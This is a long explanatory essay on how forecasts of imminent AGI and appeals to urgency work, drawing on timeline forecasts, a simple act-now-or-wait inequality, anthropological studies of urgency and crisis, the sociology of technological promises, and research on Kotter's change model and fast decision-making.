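# Urgency and imminence in AI discourse: how timelines and funding appeals use a sense of crisis

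## What does it mean to say that powerful AI is near and time is short?

People who build, fund, study or fear artificial intelligence (AI) often say that a system able to transform the economy, or to endanger humanity, will exist within a few years. They usually add that something has to happen first, such as a company raising more capital, donors paying for safety research or a legislature passing a law. Researchers have made claims like these since the field began in the 1950s. Today investors, charities and governments weigh such claims when deciding how much to spend on AI and how tightly to regulate it.

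To say that powerful AI is near and time is short is to make two claims. The first, imminence, is a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon, and like any forecast it will turn out right or wrong. The second, urgency, is that people must act now because later will be too late. Urgency is a claim about what to do, so a date alone cannot establish it.

Someone can think that preparing for powerful AI is urgent without expecting it to arrive soon. In *Broad timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) put even odds on transformative AI by 2038. By "transformative" he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology. Ord still wants governments to do much more now, because nobody can rule out an early arrival and the most useful preparations take years.

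Being sure that much better AI is coming can also be a good reason for a business to delay buying any. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully today, run a small trial, or wait. Expecting better AI raises the value to the firm of both deploying now and waiting, but it can raise the value of waiting more. This is most likely when the system installed now would be hard to upgrade and adopting later will probably be profitable. The opposite holds if the firm would learn a great deal from using AI in production, or if today's version already earns it a lot.

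### What would arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but forecasters use more precise definitions that conflict with each other. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions as well as a typical human. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A system could pass OpenAI's test and fail this one. The choice of definition strongly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence.

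People also mean different things by "arrive". Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the day a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, the day people use it widely, and the day it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so AI may spread much faster. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

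In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics mostly accepted the team's account of what the model could do but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the term's vagueness benefits investors and companies, because it keeps the promise open and lets promoters avoid being held to account in the short term. Ord defends the term by comparing the situation to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who will never agree on which step took them into it but are right to rope themselves together beforehand. This seems correct for planning, but a forecast can be checked afterwards only if the forecaster says which definition of AGI they mean.

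Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in almost every field. It is a step beyond AGI and needs its own forecast. In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Legislators do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill introduced by Sanders and Casar in September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes much of what others call AGI.

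Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Sarma and colleagues put the threshold of concern at AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research and development. If that loop ran quickly, it could squeeze years of progress into a much shorter time and leave governments little chance to react, so people often raise it when arguing for urgency. The speed-up is not guaranteed, because researchers may need more automation just to keep up the present pace, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

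### Why one year is not enough

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Most people give a single year, but a better timeline spreads probability over many dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much information a single year leaves out. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027.

Ord reproduces the distribution that Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on this happening by then, because the distribution has an early peak and a very long tail. His median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Giving either 2028 or 2030 as a summary of his view is honest but misleading,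 because a single date hides this wide range. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspaper articles that wrongly treated 2027 as a confident prediction, and others that compared the scenario's most likely year with a later median and mistakenly reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo did move his median back, but by less than those articles reported, from 2028 when the scenario came out to the end of 2030.

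For planning, the full range of possible arrival dates matters more than any single date. Ord estimates that Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance that powerful AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Anyone who plans only for the most likely term ignores nearly two thirds of the probability. A wide range also doesn't justify choosing the date one likes best. Ord compares people who do this to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

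### The premises of an appeal

When someone uses a near date to ask for money, power or a new law, the full argument has four premises:

1. The event is near.
2. The stakes are high.
3. The chance to act is closing.
4. The proposed action, which often means paying or empowering the speaker, would help.

Each can be false while the other three are true.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates the chance of that at about 6%. At that probability, an appeal that depended on the date would be weak, even if the rest of it were sound.

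The stakes can also be lower than a speaker supposes, even if the technology arrives when predicted. Some economists expect fast technical progress but slow economic change, because firms take a long time to reorganise around new tools. If they are right, a near date for AGI is a weak reason to rush through labour policy. Their argument does not apply to every danger, however. Sarma and colleagues note that a model able to help design pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it.

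Speakers often say that time to act is running out without explaining why. Belsunces Gonçalves regards this impression of a rapidly closing opportunity as a typical product of hype. But sometimes the claim rests on a mechanism that others can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would monitor large clusters of AI chips. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks to about a third of its size each year. If that rate is right, delay makes the treaty harder to enforce.

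For other problems, the chance to act may not be closing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for early preparation on many fronts and considers the objection that many of the problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. According to this objection, people can use superintelligence to solve those problems if it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended, and if it is not, preparation on the other fronts will have been wasted. Someone who accepts this can agree that superintelligence is near and the stakes enormous, and still see no reason to start now on anything except alignment.

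Finally, the proposed action may not help. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a badly implemented pause in AI development could do more harm than good. The timing of a pause also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a pause allows time for safety research but leaves everyone exposed to existing AI. In this model, a month's pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard, the running total of catastrophic risk, by 0.117, which raises the probability of coming through safely by a factor of about 1.12. Later pauses help less, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the hazard, because existing AI is already dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to prevent. If developers move their research computers to safety work during the pause, the reduction in the first month rises to 0.255, but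 the break-even point moves only to month 16.7. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a later pause could help more if stronger AI made safety research more productive.

A request for money can fail even when the donor agrees that the danger is near, grave and growing, because the donor may still doubt that the organisation would reduce it.

### Acting now or waiting

A simple inequality puts the premises together. Acting now beats waiting if

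chance × loss × share averted > cost of haste

The chance is the probability that the event happens in the period when waiting would leave people unprepared. The loss is what they would lose if it did, and the share averted is the fraction of that loss that early action would prevent. The downside of haste is everything they give up by acting before they know more.

Suppose the loss would be 100 units, early action would avert 30% of it, and haste would cause a loss of 1.5 units. If the chance of the 100-unit loss is 8%, early action is worth 0.08 × 100 × 0.3 = 2.4 units, which is more than 1.5, so it is better to act. If the chance is 3%, early action is worth 0.9 units, so it is better to wait. The two options are equal at 5%.

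| Chance | Loss | Share averted | Value of acting early | Cost of haste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Act |
| 3% | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Wait |
| 8% | 100 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 3 | Wait |
| 3% | 10,000 | 0.3 | 90 | 1.5 | Act |

The chance used in this calculation is the chance that the event comes when a programme started now would be ready but one started later would not. It is easy to misread as the chance that the event comes soon. Suppose a programme will be ready by January 2029 if the current US president starts it, and by January 2033 if the next one does. On Kokotajlo's figures, the event has a 35% chance of falling between those dates. The 28% chance that it comes earlier does not count, because the event would then be too near for even the earlier start to help. This assumes that a half-finished programme does no good, though it might do some.

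People who make urgent appeals usually leave out the downsides of acting quickly. This treats the downsides as zero, which would justify acting on any chance, however small, that the warning is right. The downsides Sarma and colleagues describe are money and staff diverted from other problems, compliance costs that large companies can bear and start-ups cannot, obstacles to open-source software, and research that never begins. These are easy to overlook beside a vivid catastrophe because they are spread thinly and arrive late, and nobody can count the inventions that did not happen. Some measures do have few downsides. Sarma and colleagues recommend building up governments' technical expertise and their capacity to test AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. Even a small chance of early arrival can justify such measures.

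If the possible loss is large enough, the date hardly affects the decision. In the last row of the table the loss is 10,000, and the decision changes at a chance of 0.05%. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% would therefore make the same decision as someone who thinks it is 8%. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, such reasoning can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

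Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending is justified without assuming a date more exact than "the next two decades". The calculation starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within those two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. If it averted only 30% of the risk, for example, the benefit would fall to $30,000 per person. At least 1% of GDP a year was still justified in most of the scenarios Jones modelled.

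Large stakes can also be a reason to build superintelligence quickly. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have on average 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. On those assumptions, launching at once raises their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. He counts the 170,000 people who die every day as the harm of delay. He still finds that a wait of months or years is often worthwhile if safety research is making progress. His calculation counts only people who are already alive. He notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile, provided they lower the risk of extinction.

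## How do anthropologists and sociologists explain claims of urgency?

Few people work through a mathematical inequality before they respond to a warning. Anthropologists and sociologists try to explain why some warnings bring money and new laws within weeks, while others with better evidence bring nothing.

In December 2022 the journal *Social Anthropology* published a special issue on "Urgency and Imminence". Its guest editors, Andreas Bandak and Paul Anderson, argue that urgency is rarely self-evident. Somebody has to claim that a situation is urgent, and the claim affects who gets resources, who keeps which rights and whose expertise counts. For instance, when a government treats an epidemic as urgent, hospitals gain funds, epidemiologists gain influence and everyone else may lose the right to gather.

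Bandak and Anderson ask who has the most invested in claims of urgency, and the French version of their abstract asks this about delay as well. They also ask which options such claims rule out, which questions they make impossible to ask, what happens when the urgency drags on and becomes routine, and when it might lead to something new. A company that predicts AGI within three years is also suggesting whose engineers the government should consult, while one that calls AGI a distant fantasy may be hoping that regulators leave it alone.

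### Urgency and danger

Some anthropologists make a stronger claim. In slides for a May 2026 seminar, Pype (2026), an anthropologist at KU Leuven, calls urgency a social construct and describes climate urgency as a practice and "not a 'fact'". This is true of feeling and declaring urgency, but some of what people feel urgent about is a matter of fact. For example, whether a cluster of AI chips will soon be too small for inspectors to find does not depend on whether anyone feels hurried. Pype's definition of urgency, "a felt, declared, or measured imperative to act now", leaves some room for this, since people can only measure something that exists.

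How urgent a danger seems can differ from how serious it is. A paper for a July 2026 conference panel that Sharma and Schwell (2026) convened found that residents of the Austrian city of Klagenfurt seldom treat heat as urgent, although their summers are getting hotter and health researchers have documented the risks of extreme heat. Richer residents have air conditioning and second homes, while poorer residents endure the heat because insecure work, illness and caring for relatives are more pressing. If people can ignore a danger this well documented, their calm or alarm about AI is poor evidence of whether it is dangerous.

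### When urgency lasts

Limor Samimian-Darash, an anthropologist at the Hebrew University, studies scenarios, the plausible stories that governments use to prepare for disasters. Since 2007 Israel has run a national exercise, Turning Point, in which emergency services practise their response to a war, terrorist attack or natural disaster. In *Practicing Uncertainty* (2016), she reports that an official who designed the scenarios told her that he wanted something serious and plausible, and that "this is not a prophecy". In *Encountering future uncertainties through scenario technology* (2023), she argues that planners use scenarios to unsettle people's expectations about the future rather than to predict it.

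*Scenarios in a Time of Urgency*, her article for the special issue, examines how scenarios were used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Planners adapted the form and content of their scenarios to the disaster, and the focus on open possibilities that had made scenarios useful for preparation became a limitation. An official who must decide this week whether to close schools, for example, wants to know next week's case numbers. Newspapers similarly looked for a definite forecast in a scenario when they reported *AI 2027* as a confident prediction.

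Samimian-Darash has since compared policy documents and planning exercises in security, public health and energy. In *Disrupting temporalities* (2026), she distinguishes crisis, emergency and urgency, which people often use interchangeably. Calling something a crisis implies that a turning point has come and that someone must interpret it and choose. Talk of emergency justifies exceptional powers and fast intervention. Talk of urgency makes constant speed and readiness seem normal. Much of the talk about a race to build AI fits this last description, because nobody has said when the race will end.

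Laurence McFalls and Mariella Pandolfi go furthest in their worry that emergencies become permanent. They have observed humanitarian interventions for twenty-five years, and they argue that outsiders gain power over people in these interventions by claiming to heal them. In their article for the special issue, they argue that COVID-19 extended this logic of "permanent emergency" to the whole planet, and that people responded with hopeful docility or blind rage.

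However, the World Health Organization declared the global COVID-19 emergency over on 5 May 2023, and the US government let its own lapse six days later, as CounterPunch's *States of Emergency and States of Exception* (2023) noted. McFalls and Pandolfi could reply that habits of obedience outlast a legal declaration, but they would then need to say what evidence could show that a permanent emergency was over.

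In *Vertigo and urgency* (2022), Daniel Knight, an anthropologist at St Andrews, compares the feeling of a long crisis to vertigo, because people who cannot end the crisis lose their sense of where they stand between past and future. He likens a sudden crisis to a cliff edge and a chronic one to captivity. Much of his evidence comes from Trikala, a town in central Greece, after years of austerity. In *Temporal Vertigo and Time Vortices on Greece's Central Plain*, he reports that some residents told him they felt "thrown back in time". In 2011 a scheme with European Union support began encouraging farmers to put solar panels on fertile land. In the following winters, people in Trikala went back to heating their homes with open fires and wood stoves, which they associated with poverty and with life before Greece became European. *Energy Talk, Temporality, and Belonging in Austerity Greece*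 shows how they used the contrast between solar panels and wood fires to talk about where they now belonged.

Urgency also makes people plan less far ahead. Knight recalls in a 2021 afterword that shoppers emptied supermarket shelves when COVID-19 arrived, and that a conference in August no longer seemed part of his near future. Predictions about AI can have a similar effect. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) describes a school visit in 2017 when a boy of about sixteen said that what he was learning would be useless tomorrow and that he would have no job or place in society. The boy may turn out to be right, but if he stopped studying and was wrong, his haste harmed him.

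In *Ethical Endeavours*, Vorhölter (2023) reads the special issue as a warning that urgent rhetoric often paralyses people or harms democracy. One study in the issue supports the point about paralysis. Mikkel Bille and Mikkel Thelle interviewed fifty-one residents of Denmark's two largest cities, starting on the first day of lockdown, and found both frantic activity and paralysis.

In a 2007 article, the anthropologist Jane Guyer argued that economists and evangelical Christians in the United States had come to think about time in a similar way. Economists told people to adjust to markets now and trust in long-run growth, and evangelicals told them to keep faith now and await the Second Coming. Neither group said much about the years in between, for which people used to plan. Someone who talks only about the next AI model and an eventual age of abundance also leaves out this middle period,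 which people need to think about when they make decisions about schools and pensions. People with short timelines would answer that it may never come.

### Deliberation and hope

Alexandra Schwell, who co-convened the 2026 panel, has called urgency the opposite of deliberation. In *Urgency*, a 2020 conference paper, she describes it as a "controlling process", the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for the ways power shapes people's habits. Someone projects a threatening future, which creates a crisis that is always about to happen and so prompts action. Schwell considers urgency an important part of securitisation, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

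Urgent claims about AI have sometimes started a debate, though. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of AGI. But Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testifying at the same hearing that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence". Schwell's description fits better when people who doubt a deadline get no chance to speak before it passes.

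The geographer Ben Anderson argues in *Emergency Futures* (2017) that declaring an emergency can also express hope, because it implies that some time remains and that action can still make a difference. His example is the Black Lives Matter movement in the United States, whose activists declared emergencies over conditions that had gone on for years. They were rejecting the usual distinction between an emergency, which demands a response, and everyday life, which people are expected to put up with. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction usually express the same hope, since people certain of doom would have little reason to campaign.

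A claim of urgency doesn't oblige anyone to respond. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, hundreds of thousands of Afghans fled to Pakistan, hoping to move on to other countries. In April 2022, some of them began a sit-in in Islamabad under the slogans "Kill Us" and "Save Us". It lasted more than five months and brought no immediate result, according to another paper for Sharma and Schwell's panel. The protesters faced a real danger and made a vivid claim, but they had little influence and felt the world had forgotten them once war began in Ukraine.

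In her essay for the special issue, Janet Roitman asks why some claims of urgency come to be accepted as true and others do not. Once a claim is accepted, people stop debating it and use it as a premise. For example, someone who asks what governments should do before AGI arrives has already accepted that it will arrive.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Sociologists of technology answer Roitman's question through the sociology of expectations, which studies how shared promises about a technology direct money, work and policy before the technology exists. Audétat traces the field's growth since the 1990s to the spread of competitive research funding, which gave scientists more reason to make promises.

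A 1993 study by Ulrike Felt compared how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. An IBM laboratory in Zurich had made an important discovery in 1986, but newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria mostly kept to technical details. The American press wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. Most US universities knew that they depended on public money and so needed public support. Reporters in all four countries were describing the same physics, so the greater urgency in the American coverage cannot have come from the physics.

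The best-known model in the field is Harro van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, which he developed in the early 1990s:

1. Researchers make a broad promise, such as that gene therapy will cure inherited diseases.
2. Funders who find the promise credible provide money, and for a while they don't press for results.
3. Funders, users and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements, such as a successful trial in patients. What the researchers said they could do becomes something they must do.
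4. Funders and others judge progress against those requirements.
5. The researchers strengthen, soften or withdraw the promise, and a new round begins if enough people are still convinced.

Audétat points out that the results can fall far short of the original promise, as long as they are good enough to win another round of funding.

Recent AI research seems to follow this pattern. A 2020 OpenAI paper suggested that larger language models perform better. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the success of ChatGPT reinforced this claim and made AGI more believable. On van Lente's account, such a finding also creates a requirement, because a laboratory that accepts it must keep building larger models or explain why it has stopped.

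The cycle sometimes breaks down. Audétat describes projects that delivered results but lost their funding because investors did not find them attractive. Others never produced the promised breakthrough and kept their funding anyway, as if they could postpone the requirement forever. Years of investment in AGI are therefore weak evidence that it is coming, but they do not show that the promise is empty either.

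*A Sociology of Expectations*, by Nik Brown and Mike Michael (2003), explains that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, because nobody can yet point to its usefulness and investment depends on expectations. Their example is clinical biotechnology, including gene therapy, where failed expectations badly damaged the credibility of professions, institutions and companies. People who expect to stay in a field therefore have a reason not to overpromise, although the damage often falls on colleagues who promised nothing.

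### Where urgency enters the promise

According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a promise about technology needs legitimacy, meaning that people have a reason to give up other options for its sake, and credibility, meaning that they believe it can come true. Urgency helps to supply the legitimacy. A promoter says that the technology will solve a pressing problem and that whoever is late will lose. In Europe, the pressing problem is often the fear of falling behind.

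The problem can change while the proposed solution stays the same. In the 1980s advocates of genetically modified crops offered them as the answer to world hunger, and later as an answer to global warming as well. Both claims could be true, but if an organisation keeps asking for the same thing while its reasons change, a donor should check whether the latest reason would be enough by itself.

Joly also notices a shift from arguments about progress to arguments about moral duty. He quotes a US commerce official who said in 2004 that it would be "unethical" to try to halt nanotechnology, given its potential to feed the hungry and cure disease. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about AI in 2023, calling deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Bostrom also counts such deaths, but weighs them against the risk of launching AI too early.

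To win credibility, a promoter first needs the support of specialists. Presenting progress as a law of nature also helps. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Joly points out that people made this "law", and that calling it one suggests that the future it describes is inescapable. The prediction was almost self-fulfilling, because companies spent what it took to keep up with it.

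The sociologist Robert Merton's classic case of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which makes it fail because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Technologies can benefit in a similar way. Each new user makes a technology cheaper to produce, better understood and more useful to others, while alternatives that lacked early support may disappear. Joly thinks this happened in agriculture, where research on genetically modified plants shut out ecological methods that might have brought wide benefits.

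If investors believe that AGI is close, the chips and researchers they pay for may bring it closer. Evidence that a company promoted a forecast to raise money therefore doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong. A warning can also turn out to be false because people acted on it in time to prevent the disaster.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

The religion scholar Robert Geraci compared AI with apocalyptic religion in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He read popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others, and found in them the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, writers are dissatisfied with the present world, expect a far better one to replace it soon, and believe that people will receive new bodies to live in it. In the modern version, intelligent machines transform the world, and people join them by copying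 their minds into computers. Geraci also thought that these visions helped bring robotics prestige and funding.

The parallel is closest for writers who promise salvation. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who introduced the term AGI, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes its prediction that people who choose to "leave biology behind" will have an indefinite lifespan. The parallel is weaker for people who warn that AI may kill everyone. In the ancient texts God guarantees the outcome, whereas most of these campaigners want to prevent it, and many consider it well short of certain.

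The reasons for religious urgency can also change. Jan Jensen, another contributor to the special issue, studied a Pentecostal church in the Faroe Islands whose members feel bound to spread the Gospel. They still feel a duty to convert others, but they have begun to say less about the threat of Hell and more about a "Gospel of Life".

Even a close likeness to religion or fiction would not show that a prediction is false. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs cause mass destruction and end a world war. Audétat reports that the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and that it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that others must build such a bomb before the Nazis did. Wells had said in a 1924 interview that practical uses of atomic science might be centuries away, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

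The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made an equally startling prediction in 1923, that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950, and he was wrong. In 1930, people trying to judge which prediction would come true would have had to look at the physics and the biology, not at which one sounded more like a myth.

### Deep hype

Haldane's prediction could be proved wrong because he gave a date. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI can't be tested this way. He calls them "deep hype", meaning long-lasting overpromising about a transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, which almost nobody can check in the present. Ordinary hype presents an opportunity that is closing quickly and often ends in disappointment, whereas deep hype keeps the opportunity open, so investors stay interested and the disappointment never comes. His other examples are nuclear fusion and quantum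 computing, which always seem just out of reach.

Belsunces Gonçalves draws on public statements by people and organisations prominent in the debate, including OpenAI's statements of its mission, Altman's blog posts, an essay by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, Andreessen's manifesto, testimony to the US Senate and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He groups the uncertainties in these statements into nine areas. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. He argues that speakers fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that people take for fact because scientists and engineers present them.

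The method can show how these people talk, but not how typical their statements are, because he gives no rule for choosing them. He also places the open letter six days after the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, although he correctly dates it to 22 March, almost eight weeks before the hearing. The letter therefore cannot have been a response to Altman's testimony.

A larger problem is the paper's position on whether AGI is possible. Belsunces Gonçalves first calls this controversial, but later says that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". A study of what people say cannot establish that. If AGI is feasible, the statements he collected might still be exaggerated, but they would be about something that could be built.

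His account of timing is also hard to test, because it explains near and distant dates for AGI equally well. He interprets leaders' claims that AGI is near as pressure to invest quickly and regulate lightly, and their claims that it is far off as a way to avoid being held to account. He criticizes promises about AGI for being hard to test too, though several of the predictions he quotes are easier to check than his theory.

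| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Only together with many other forecasts |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Roughly: 3,000 days would end in late 2032 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Possibly as early as 2026, or much later | No, because almost any date would fit |
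| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents will soon join the workforce | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind | June 2025 | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | Yes, if he says what counts as a beginning |

Altman was right about agents at least in programming, where they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei's statement is the best example of deep hype in the table, but Anthropic later committed itself to early 2027, which is soon. Whether or not AGI arrives by 2028, that single result cannot show that Legg's 50% forecast was wrong. Someone would have to collect many forecasts and check whether about half of the events given a 50% chance happened.

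The predictions are also some evidence against Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI stays on an "ever-receding technological horizon". In 2011, Legg's even-odds date for AGI was seventeen years away. If that gap had stayed the same, the leaders who spoke in 2024 and 2025 would have named dates in the early 2040s, but their dates run from 2026 to the early 2030s. Five statements that Belsunces Gonçalves chose himself are too few to settle the matter.

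## Does creating a sense of urgency work?

People who make urgent claims want someone to act. Managers and health officials often create urgency on purpose, so researchers have had many chances to study when it gets people to act and whether they then act well.

### Kotter's advice to managers

The best-known advice on the subject comes from Kotter (1995), in *Leading Change*, an article for the *Harvard Business Review*. John Kotter, a Harvard Business School professor, had spent a decade watching more than 100 companies try to remake themselves, including Ford, General Motors and British Airways. A few succeeded, a few failed utterly, and most ended up somewhere in between, usually closer to failure. He concluded that successful companies go through eight steps:

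1. Establish a sense of urgency.
2. Form a group with enough power to lead the change.
3. Create a vision of where the company is going.
4. Communicate that vision.
5. Remove obstacles, so that other people can act on it.
6. Plan for early, visible improvements.
7. Build on those improvements to change more.
8. Make the new ways of working permanent.

Kotter puts urgency first because change needs the help of many people, and people who see no problem won't help. He reported that well over half of the companies he observed failed at this step. He judged urgency high enough when about 75% of a company's managers were honestly convinced that business as usual was "totally unacceptable".

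In the more successful companies, someone always got people to discuss unpleasant facts, such as shrinking profit margins or a new competitor. In a few of the most successful, a group "manufactured a crisis". One chief executive engineered the largest accounting loss in the company's history, which brought heavy pressure from Wall Street. The president of one division commissioned its first survey of customer satisfaction, knowing the results would be terrible, and published them. The survey revealed an existing problem, but the loss was at least partly the chief executive's own work, and employees who found that out would have had reason to doubt the next alarm.

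Kotter did not equate urgency with hurrying through the other steps, and he warned that companies that skip steps get only "the illusion of speed". In his 2008 book *A Sense of Urgency*, he distinguished true urgency, a determination to do something every day about real opportunities and dangers, from false urgency, anxious activity that looks like progress but changes nothing. A team that holds a crisis meeting every morning but never decides anything has false urgency. Stephanie Overby's *How leaders can create a sense of urgency* quotes him on people who run as fast as they can and think this makes them urgent, "when in fact they are simply anxious".

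The distinction between true and false urgency is useful but easy to abuse. If a manager calls the urgency false only after a project fails, no failure can count against the advice to create urgency.

Kotter's evidence is also weak. He compared companies he happened to know, and his article does not explain how he measured the 75% or what counted as success. Managers at a company that changed successfully may remember more agreement than there was. *Leading changes*, a critique of his work, points out that he was open about drawing neither examples nor major ideas from any published source except his own writing.

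Appelbaum, Habashy and colleagues (2012), in *Back to the future*, searched fifteen years of literature for support for each step of Kotter's model. They found support for most of the steps and no evidence against the model. But they found no study that had tested all eight steps together, so they couldn't tell whether the order matters, or whether companies that follow the whole model do better than companies that don't. Much of the supporting data was Kotter's own. Pollack and Pollack (2014), in *Using Kotter's Eight Stage Process to manage an organisational change*, quote Appelbaum and colleagues' remark that "Kotter validated Kotter". Appelbaum and colleagues thought the model was popular more because its format is simple and usable than because of any scientific consensus.

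Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer (2018), in *Successful Organizational Change*, were harsher about the first step. They compared seven popular models of change with the research and concluded that the research does not support an early focus on urgency, particularly when urgency replaces a careful diagnosis of the problem. Employees react better to a change when they think managers have planned it and when they understand the reasons for it. Kotter had also recommended "excessive" goals to shake people out of complacency, but people tend to reject impossible goals or cut corners to reach them. The two reviews may disagree partly because Appelbaum and colleagues also counted writing by practitioners, many of whom had learned their trade from Kotter.

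### Threat and rigidity

Stouten and colleagues also worry that urgency makes people afraid, and that fear makes them rigid. The idea comes from a 1981 article by Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, who drew together earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations. They proposed that all three respond to a threat in much the same way, by taking in less information, passing control to fewer people and falling back on what they already know how to do.

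Falling back on a practised response can work well against a familiar threat, as when firefighters face an ordinary house fire, but it works badly against a new threat that the response doesn't fit. The article offered a theory and no new experiment, so it gives no figure for how strong the effect is or how often it occurs. If the theory is right, alarm is least helpful in the situation that people who warn about AI describe, where governments have no practised response.

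### Fast decisions

Urgency is also supposed to help by making people decide sooner. Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of eight microcomputer firms found that those that made strategic decisions quickly performed better. Their leaders still followed up-to-date figures on their own operations and watched what competitors were developing, and they shared power, which avoided conflict. Eight firms are too few to rule out other explanations, such as that successful firms find it easier to decide. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally (2003) tested the link between speed and performance with data from 318 chief executives. Firms whose executives decided faster went on to grow more and make more profit.

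Other researchers found the opposite. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2005 study in which new firms that made fast decisions were less likely to survive. It also describes a firm that got caught in a cycle of faster and faster decisions and went bankrupt.

Shepherd and colleagues thought the answer might depend on the market. They studied one recent strategic decision at each of 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees. One senior manager rated how quickly the firm had decided and what its market was like. Another rated how good the decision turned out to be, so one manager's pride in it couldn't raise both the speed and quality ratings.

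Across all the firms, speed had almost no connection with quality. A statistical model that included factors such as the firm's size and how thoroughly managers had analysed the decision explained 25% of the variation in quality, and adding speed raised this only to 26%. The connection appeared when Shepherd and colleagues separated markets by how fast they changed and how many opportunities they offered. In the table, *t* is the estimated effect of speed divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

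| Type of market | Effect of deciding faster | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing, many opportunities | Better decisions | 4.02 | below 0.001 |
| Fast-changing, hostile | Worse decisions | −2.23 | 0.028 |
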